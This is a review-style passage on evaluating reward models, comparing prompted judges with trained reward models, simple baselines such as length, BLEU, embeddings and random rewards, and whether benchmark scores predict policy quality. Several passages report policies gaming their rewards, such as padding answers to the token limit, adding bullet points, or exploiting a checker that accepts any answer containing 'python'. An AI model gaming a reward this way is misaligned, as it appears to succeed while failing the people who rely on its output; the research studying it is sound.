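Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.4 on maths, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.1. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* doubts that Flash is that much better at judging maths. The gap may come from how the benchmark prompted Pro or parsed its replies, and a single prompted score can't rule that out.

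### Results from 2026

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports scores for newer prompted models. On RewardBench 2, GPT-5 scored 83.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored 80.1, compared with 80.7 for INF-ORM, the best of the four trained reward models with heads. GPT-5 also had the highest average over all seven test sets, at 74.6, compared with 71.8 for INF-ORM.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones. INF-ORM's score rose from 76.5 to 80.7 although the model had not changed, probably because the scores were averaged differently. If every question outside Ties counts equally, INF-ORM's 2025 domain scores average 81.0, because the difficult instruction-following questions then carry 9% of the weight instead of 17%. The same calculation reproduces the newer scores of two other trained models to within 0.1 points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a prompted model,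 it gives 81.4, but the newer table has 77.1. The four-point difference probably comes from a different prompt or format, which affects a prompted model but not a trained head.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) shows how much a good prompt can add. Its judges are open-weight models with no extra training. For each pair of answers, the judge follows a general rubric, a written set of principles, to list the important differences, write criteria that fit them, and compare the answers on each criterion. The trained models in the comparison include the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The tests include RM-Bench, where a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word and may be longer or better formatted.

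| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B with rubric | 90.7 | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b with rubric | 85.7 | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with rubric | 75.1 | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

The prompted judges lead by a wide margin on JudgeBench, where the judge can work out the answer. On RM-Bench, the best prompted judge and the best trained reward model score equally well. The two scorers based on Qwen3-8B give the cleanest comparison because they use different methods on the same underlying model. The one trained on 26 million preference pairs scored 3 points higher on RewardBench 2, while the one using a rubric scored 16 points higher on JudgeBench.

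The judges were untrained, but their rubric was tuned. A second model was trained to propose edits to it, and a search kept the versions that worked best with Qwen3-235B on a separate set of preference pairs. With the original rubric, Qwen3-235B scored 85.4 on RewardBench 2, 1.3 points above the best trained model, so most of its final 6.6-point lead came from tuning the rubric. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the judge load checklists or run code when a question requires it.

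Trained models still do better on some tests. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgements of long answers, the top models are mostly trained ones with heads, while many strong general-purpose models rank in the middle. Small prompted models also do poorly when the labels reflect a particular taste. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agreed with the gold-standard scorer on 60.0% of story pairs before training and 83.2% after it. Larger models can partly make up for the lack of training. GPT-5 matched 76% of the labels on a test drawn from the same Reddit stories.

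### What reasoning before the verdict adds

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Qwen3 models let the user switch this on or off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used the switch to test the same models as judges in both modes. They ran every RewardBench pair in both orders and measured compute in arithmetic operations. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with the average taken over the four categories:

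| Method | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 79.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1× |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2× |
| Written rubric | 84.0 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3× |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4× |
| Reasoning | 89.7 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8× |

Reasoning added 10.5 points for less than twice the compute. Worked examples added 4.5 points and used far more compute, because the model had to reread them for every pair. The compute figure for the reference answers doesn't include producing them.

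The exception was Safety, where the rubric beat reasoning by almost 8 points, probably because the labels follow a policy that the model can't work out by reasoning. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got 46.6% on Chat Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing.

A later paper, *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same division. It compared Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes made the verdicts worse. In some of the failures, the model brought in irrelevant considerations. The gap also shrank as the models grew, because larger models judged better without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a router that turns reasoning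 on only for pairs where it is likely to be worth the extra computation.

Wang and colleagues seem to contradict this. They tested judges with and without a brief explanation before the rating. When the score was the mean over the judge's rating probabilities, the judges did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. After writing an explanation, a model tends to concentrate its probability on a single rating, so the probabilities carry less information. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average spread of the ratings fell by more than half. But those judges were older models without a trained reasoning mode, and the effect of a few sentences of explanation on them is a poor guide to how long reasoning affects a model trained to use it.

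### When a prompted model is a fair baseline

Comparisons can be unfair to either side, but the most common problem in recent papers is an outdated prompted baseline. *RightDiff* and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, both from November 2026, use GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, as their prompted baselines. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.6 on the first RewardBench for its 8-billion-parameter model and 86.7 for GPT-4o. It copies the baseline figures from a 2024 paper. In the January 2026 results above, GPT-5, which is itself no longer new, scored almost 19 points more than GPT-4o on RewardBench 2, so a reward model could beat GPT-4o comfortably and still lose to GPT-5.

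A better baseline for measuring what the training added is the model that the reward model started from. In *RM-OPD* (2026), for example, prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 66.3% over 16 benchmark subsets, while RISE-Judge, a judge trained from a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, averaged 74.1%. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that developers often choose a small fine-tuned judge over a prompted frontier model, and this kind of gain explains why.

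**Speed and price** matter if the scorer will be used in training. An average 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes to score RewardBench 2 on Malik and colleagues' hardware, or roughly 15 answers a second. A prompted model takes much longer to write out a verdict, especially if it reasons first. Reinforcement learning needs scores for a huge number of answers, and *Open Rubric System* rules out commercial models for this because of their prices and rate limits. A slow prompted model can still show how much accuracy is attainable, but a reward model that scores two points lower may be the better choice for training.

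A baseline's prompt should be tuned as thoroughly as the reward model it is compared with. Researchers routinely try many settings for their own reward model, then give the baseline one generic prompt. A better rubric raised Qwen3-235B's score by 5.3 points, more than many improvements reported in reward-modelling papers. Prompts should be tuned on data separate from the test set. *Beyond Rubrics* sets aside 100 questions from each of five RewardBench 2 domains to develop its instructions and tests on the other 1,263.

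Malik and colleagues report the better of two formats for each prompted model, which gives those models a small advantage because the choice uses the test questions. If two formats are equally good and each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the higher score will be too high by σ/√π on average, or about 0.7 points when σ is 1.2 points. The real bias is probably smaller, since both formats use the same questions and their errors are partly correlated. Forcing every model into one format could easily do more harm, given how much the best format varies.

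Exposure to the benchmark is harder to rule out. RewardBench 2 has been public since June 2025, so a general-purpose model trained after that may have seen its questions and labels, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* limits this risk for its own models by using benchmarks released no more than a month before the model it starts from, but later general-purpose models in the same table may still have seen those benchmarks. Trained reward models can have a similar problem when their developers choose data and settings with a public benchmark in mind. Malik and colleagues suspect this happened with the first RewardBench, because its scores predicted RewardBench 2 scores less well for other developers' models than for the models Malik and colleagues trained.

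## What does beating a baseline show about a reward model?

Beating a baseline shows that a reward model has learned something the baseline lacks. A lead over guessing is therefore weak evidence, while a lead over the same language model before preference training is much stronger. If a crude reward trains a policy as well as a reward model does, the reward model may be weak, but the test may also be easy, or the policy might have improved under almost any reward.

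### What each baseline isolates

The table lists six baselines, roughly in order of how much information they use. The backbone is the language model that developers turned into the reward model. The accuracies are invented, as is the reward model, which ranks 78% of 1,000 test pairs correctly.

| Baseline | What it draws on | What a lead over it isolates | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
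| Guessing | Nothing | Any link between scores and labels | 50% |
| Length rule | Which answer is longer | Information besides length | 64% |
| Similarity to a reference | One good answer to the prompt | Judgement beyond resemblance to that answer | 70% |
| Frozen head | An unchanged model's features and the preference labels | The benefit of changing the model's weights | 71% |
| Prompted backbone | The same model, without the labels | The benefit of preference training | 76% |
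| Larger general model | A more capable model, without the labels | Whether training makes up for smaller size | 82% |

This reward model beats the length rule by 14 points but its own prompted backbone by only 2. Suppose the reward model and the backbone disagree on 160 pairs, and the reward model is right on 90 of them. Its lead is then 90 − 70 = 20 pairs, with a standard error of about √160 = 12.6 pairs. The 95% interval for the lead is −0.5 to 4.5 points, so preference training may have added nothing.

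Even with a 14-point lead over the length rule, the reward model could still get half the pairs wrong when the shorter answer is better. The longer answer is better in 640 of the 1,000 pairs. Suppose the reward model gets 600 of those right, but only 180 of the other 360. It disagrees with the length rule on 220 pairs and is right on 180 of them, so it has clearly learned something besides length.

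The order in the table is approximate because the baselines use different information. A similarity score uses a reference answer that the reward model never receives, and a frozen head uses labels that the prompted backbone doesn't have. The reward model's lead over the backbone can also reflect both training and a change in output format, since a prompted model writes a verdict while a classic reward model outputs a number. Comparing against a frozen head trained on the same pairs helps separate these two effects.

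### Length as the whole reward

A baseline can also replace the reward model in policy training. An early and influential test came from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama-7B policies on three kinds of data: web questions with human labels (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes (Stack), and conversations with synthetic labels (RLCD). In one version they replaced the reward model with a formula that uses only the answer's length:

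R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1, an answer of 117 tokens scores 0.75, and an answer of 312 tokens scores 0. Prompted models then compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's answers on 500 new prompts per dataset.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
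| Length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length only, no penalty for drifting from the starting policy | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The judges may have liked long answers, but training on length must have changed something besides length. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model rules out easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, and pushes the policy towards more descriptive answers.

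On WebGPT, the trained reward model was right for 61.5% of pairs, compared with 55.7% for always choosing the longer answer. Its accuracy fell to 52.6% after the researchers balanced the training pairs by length, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the trained model scored 80% and the length rule 63.1%, but the higher accuracy didn't lead to a better policy. The judges rated the policy trained with the length-only reward equally good.

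### Word overlap with a reference answer

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of an answer's words and short phrases also occur in a reference answer. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the shares of the answer's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match. With equal weights,

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. Researchers have long considered BLEU a poor measure of open-ended writing.

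Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested it on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers with human preferences. The length rule agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs, BLEU with five references on 74.2%, and two trained reward models on 76.7% and 77.6%. (The paper elsewhere gives the second reward model's figure as 75.6%.)

BLEU is simple, but the references it uses contain a lot of information. A single reference written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one written by a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters gave 60.9%, less than the length rule. Comparing an answer with a strong model's answer indirectly uses the strong model as a judge, so this baseline is closer to the larger general model than its formula suggests.

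Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a reward in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All methods used the same 5,000 training prompts, most of them writing tasks. The figures are averages over four benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
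|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved the larger Qwen model by 10.3 points, compared with 11.6 for the reward model. On the smaller Qwen model, the gains were 3.7 and 6.1 points. The random-reward control shows that not just any reward makes these Qwen models better at following instructions.

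Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which policy wrote them. One rated the BLEU policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward model's policy in the remaining 47.5%. The ratings support calling the two policies "roughly comparable" more than calling them "equal".

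### Similarity between embeddings

Word overlap penalizes a good paraphrase. A reward based on embeddings avoids this by comparing the meaning of the answer and the reference, as far as an embedding model captures it. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

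Even mediocre answers on the right topic can have fairly high similarity, so researchers often subtract a threshold τ and rescale the rest:

R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and R = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

where s is the cosine similarity. With τ = 0.6, an answer with similarity 0.55 earns nothing, one with 0.7 earns 0.25 and one with 0.8 earns 0.5.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this form to teach Tibetan to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their embedding model was multilingual, and at first the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese in one answer, so they added a reward for keeping to one language. In translation, the combined rewards reached an average embedding similarity of 0.72 to the references, compared with 0.64 when BLEU replaced the embedding reward. This comparison favours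 the embedding reward because it trains the policy for embedding similarity.

A more independent comparison used GPT-5.2 to judge the embedding-trained policy against one trained to imitate the references. The embedding-trained policy won on headlines, 51.2% to 35.1%, but lost on translation, 33.5% to 59.2%. There are many good ways to write a headline, which may be why rewarding meaning worked better on that task than copying the references' wording.

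There is less evidence comparing embedding rewards with judge rewards. In *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a model to explain people's emotions from video, sound and text. Their reward checks whether each annotated clue, such as a furrowed brow, closely matches a clause in the model's reasoning, using a similarity threshold of 0.5. Their system averaged 81.1 on nine datasets, compared with 75.6 for their reproduction of AffectGPT-R1, which uses a language-model judge for its reasoning reward.

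The similarity reward accounts for only 1.6 points of that 5.5-point lead. Han and colleagues' baseline already scored 77.9 without it. Adding it raised the score to 79.5, and a separate training loss supplied the rest of the gain. A controlled test would change only the reward, replacing embedding similarity with a judge's score.

### PrefBERT and the need for a reference

PrefBERT lies between a similarity formula and a full reward model. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, built it from ModernBERT, a text encoder with 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the answer together, turns them into one embedding h, and outputs a score between 0 and 1:

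r = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

They trained it to minimize squared error on 19,000 answers with ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 1. They then used four rewards to train the same 3-billion-parameter policy. A GPT-4 judge rated the answers, and four of the authors rated a sample covering 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer.

| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
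|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore (embedding similarity) | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| 3-billion-parameter reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the policy trained with PrefBERT about the same as one trained with a reward model 20 times larger. Human raters scored the PrefBERT policy much higher, because training with the larger reward model had led the other policy to write as much as the token limit allowed. The human ratings are inconsistent, since PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 can't be an average of its ratings on the three datasets, which are all between 3.5 and 3.6. PrefBERT still ranks first among the trained policies on either set of numbers.

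In the same table, GPT-4 rated the policies trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore below the starting policy. This seems to contradict *BLEUBERI*, where a BERTScore reward worked about as well as BLEU and both improved the policy. The references probably explain much of the difference. When Li and colleagues trained the policy to imitate their references, which included casual Reddit replies, GPT-4's rating fell to 2.59, whereas imitating the references in *BLEUBERI* raised scores. Li and colleagues also started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from resembling an ordinary answer.

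A reference-based reward requires a suitable reference. Translation datasets come with translations, news articles with headlines, and many instruction datasets with written answers. Mathematics problems often have an answer key, but word overlap is a poor way to check answers against it because equivalent expressions can look different. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports an audit in which even dedicated checkers, tested in four configurations, accepted only between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of the right answer.

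Ordinary chat prompts have no reference until someone writes one or a strong model generates it. For a poem or a piece of advice, a single reference is only one of many good answers. It can still provide a useful reward: the *BLEUBERI* policy scored 66.7 on creative tasks, compared with the reward model's 67.2. But a judge that can recognize several kinds of good answer has an advantage in principle.

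### Random and wrong rewards in mathematics

One surprising baseline is a reward that contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, varying only the rule for giving an answer a reward of 1. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Answers that earn a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
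| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching the model's own earlier majority vote | 27.1 points |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A random half | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

A researcher who tested a new reward only on this model could report a gain of 20 points for a reward that does nothing useful. The gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

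Shao and colleagues point to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions, without running it. Before training, 65% of its solutions included code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training, even with spurious rewards, more than 90% included code. But this shift can't fully explain the improvement. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have lifted the score to 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 = 57.6%, a gain of 8 points. Even if every solution had included code, the gain would have been only 11.5 points.

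In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that rewards assigned by coin toss can strengthen a model's existing habits at the expense of rarer behaviour. They attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can grow in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

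Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that account. They derive bounds on the clipping effect and conclude that it carries no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, which may or may not help. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards mostly failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

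Other researchers doubt that the gains reflect better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen2.5's initial training data included popular mathematics benchmarks. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards steadily improved performance beyond the starting model's limits. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated the starting models' scores. Better prompts and generation settings could account for part of the reported gains. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% with no training.

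These explanations can all be partly true. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that two starting models changed by different amounts when trained on the same answers and random rewards. It proposes that random updates can strengthen useful behaviour if the starting model can already produce it. Researchers still dispute which model families show the effect, but a random reward can't teach a model which answers are correct.

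### Telling a weak reward model from an easy test

When a simple baseline nearly matches a reward model on preference pairs, testing a stronger scorer on the same pairs can help explain why. If the stronger scorer does much better, the reward model is weak; otherwise, the remaining errors may be noise in the labels. In Chang and colleagues' test, BLEU and reward models of 8 and 27 billion parameters all scored within 3.4 points of one another. This narrow range suggests that the test could do little to separate good scorers, though all three could also share a weakness.

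In policy training, the necessary controls are the starting policy with a well-chosen prompt, a random reward, and a second model family. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends the last two. Subtracting the gain from a random reward gives a rough estimate of how much the reward's information contributed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the estimate is 7.7 points of a 29.1-point gain (29.1 − 21.4). For the reward model in *BLEUBERI*'s Qwen2.5-7B experiment, it is 10.6 points of an 11.6-point gain (11.6 − 1.0). The *BLEUBERI* result is therefore better evidence that the reward mattered, even though its raw gain is smaller.

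Two rewards that train similarly good policies may still differ greatly in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the reward reversed on 40% of the questions, and to 75.9% with correct rewards. Two rewards can also tie in a short training run even though one has a fault that matters later. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

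## Does a higher benchmark score lead to a better policy?

A reward model with a higher benchmark score is usually better at picking the best of several finished answers. The score is much less useful for predicting how good a policy will be after reinforcement learning with that reward model. Very poor reward models lead to poor policies, but among decent ones the score is a poor predictor of which will lead to the best policy, and a top-scoring model can lead to a worse policy than a mediocre one.

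### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results in both uses. For best-of-N, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model trained to imitate good answers, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests covering maths, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. They then calculated how well the model would have done if each of 113 reward models had picked its answers. The average result had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's benchmark score, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none.

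They deliberately chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice between them hardly mattered, and results on the different tests stopped correlating even with one another. The 0.87 therefore applies to policies weak enough that choosing well among their answers improves the results.

For reinforcement learning, they trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models, using the standard algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The last two columns of the table use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

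| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own lineage, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately bad ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the same lineage, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from another lineage | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

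The nine matched reward models differed by 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. Training the same starting model with DPO on similar preference data gives a policy that scores 60.3, so these runs may have reached the limit of what a policy can learn from the data.

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores also gave the best best-of-16 results, yet they barely improved the policy. The top scorer, at 72.9 on the benchmark, raised the policy's score from 54.1 to 54.5. All three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy belongs to the Tulu family, a separate line of post-training on the same Llama base model. Differences in training data can't explain the weaker results, because one of the Llama-based reward models used the same preference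 data, learning rate and number of passes as two Tulu-based ones. It scored about 10 points higher on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it reached only 56.4, while the policies trained with the other two reached 59.5 and 60.3. Weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point didn't close this gap.

Malik and colleagues didn't test why lineage matters, but they found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models do, which might pull a policy in an unhelpful direction. The Llama-based reward models were good at ranking the starting policy's answers, at least on the best-of-16 prompts. The problem may therefore be the size of the gaps between their scores, or how they score the policy's answers once training has changed those answers. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring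 reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

For each PPO run, the researchers report the best intermediate checkpoint over several settings. This shows how good a policy a careful team could train with a reward model, but it would hide a collapse that follows early improvement.

### An earlier test with human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had already tried to link benchmark scores to the policies that reward models produce in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single model. Distinguishing between one model's responses to the same prompt is close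 to what a reward model has to do in training.

To find out which scores mattered, the researchers used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The starting policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model's top answer became the chosen one, and an answer from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. The researchers trained one copy on each reward model's pairs with DPO, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes.

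The best policy had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the model before training. On the Arena's scale, that gap corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. A larger reward model did not always produce a better policy. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored 1204, while the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version scored 1173.

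Pairwise accuracy on the human preferences was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with them, and a reward model's ability to reproduce the overall ranking of 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with them. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories predicted the scores better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any area where the reward is unreliable.

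With only nine policies, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and category, so the strongest correlation is probably somewhat inflated. DPO used only answers from the starting policy, so the experiment didn't test how well the reward models work when the policy changes during training.

A benchmark may predict policy quality better if it resembles the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants, reports that its scores correlate better with best-of-N and PPO results than those of earlier benchmarks of personal preference. But it evaluates the policies by the same kind of personal criteria that define its labels, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

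### Similar scores, different policies

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest counterexample in *R-Align*. They took two generative reward models with almost identical accuracy and used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. The policy earned a reward of 1 if the reward model preferred its answer to a stored answer from another model, and −1 if not. Answers much longer than the stored one also got −1.

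The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on maths, science, coding and chat tests kept improving when Qwen3-14B was the reward model, but collapsed when the reward model was RRM-32B, which was specially trained to judge answers.

The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro compare each reward model's explanations with reference explanations, which Gemini had also written. They counted how often a reward model reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason, such as praising an answer for its bullet points when its real merit was empathy.

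| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, as pairs | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy, RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

A reward model that gives higher scores to answers with more bullet points can pick the better answers on a benchmark if those answers happen to have more of them. During training, the policy can add bullet points without improving anything else, and the reward model will give higher scores to answers that are no better.

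Lai and colleagues trained policies with seven reward models. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' average scores, depending on the benchmark, while the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. The low figures for accuracy depend heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, all built from Qwen3, the correlations for accuracy calculated from the published scores are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 on the three benchmarks. Accuracy therefore predicted policy scores reasonably well among the Qwen3 models, but not for RRM-32B.

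Even among related models, a higher benchmark score did not always lead to a better policy. Training Qwen3-8B to predict labels raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with it averaged 57.6, compared with 58.1 for the policy trained with the original Qwen3-8B. When the training also required a matching reason, accuracy was almost the same, at 89.8%, but the policy averaged 59.7.

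*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) offers more support for using a larger reward model, though not for choosing one by its benchmark score. It trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest reward model produced the best Arena-Hard score after an adjustment for length and formatting. The policy trained with it also scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, than the policy trained with the smallest, while coding results differed by less than 1 point. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to earn more reward by writing longer answers.

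RewardBench scores broadly tracked the quality of these reward models, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better Arena-Hard result. The developers suspect that scores above 90 on the first RewardBench are too close to the maximum to show important differences, and that how easily a reward model can be exploited matters more.

The training recipe also affected the results. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, training at first collapsed after about 350 steps. Averaging the loss differently and limiting extreme rewards kept it stable for 950 steps, and the policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8. The reward model and its benchmark score did not change. The same techniques made little difference when a different policy was trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. A comparison that uses one recipe for every reward model can therefore underrate those that need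 such techniques to keep training stable.

### A correct ranking can still teach slowly

Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, but policy training depends on it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of a policy's own answers to a prompt are spread:

V = Σ p(y) (r(y) − r̄)²

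Here p(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, r(y) is that answer's reward, and r̄ is the policy's average reward on that prompt.

Suppose a policy writes three answers, A, B and C, with equal probability. Their true qualities are 1, 0 and −1, so the average quality is 0. Two reward models score them as follows:

| | True quality | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
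| Answer A | 1 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Answer C | −1 | −0.02 | −0.3 |
| Pairs in the right order | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | – | 0.0003 | 0.42 |
| Average true quality after one step | – | 0.004 | 0.145 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has one adjustable number that determines its probability. A training step of size 1 changes that number by p(y) × (r(y) − r̄). For answer A, the change is 0.007 with X and 0.3 with Y. The probability of A rises from 33.3% to 33.6% with X, and to 43.9% with Y. Reward model Y makes a mistake that X avoids, but one step with Y improves the policy over 30 times as much as one step with X.

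Multiplying all of X's scores by 45 would remove its disadvantage, so the comparison is fair only if both reward models use the same overall scale. Even then, X could have this problem if its scores ranged from −1 to 1 on answers in general but were nearly equal on the answers this policy writes.

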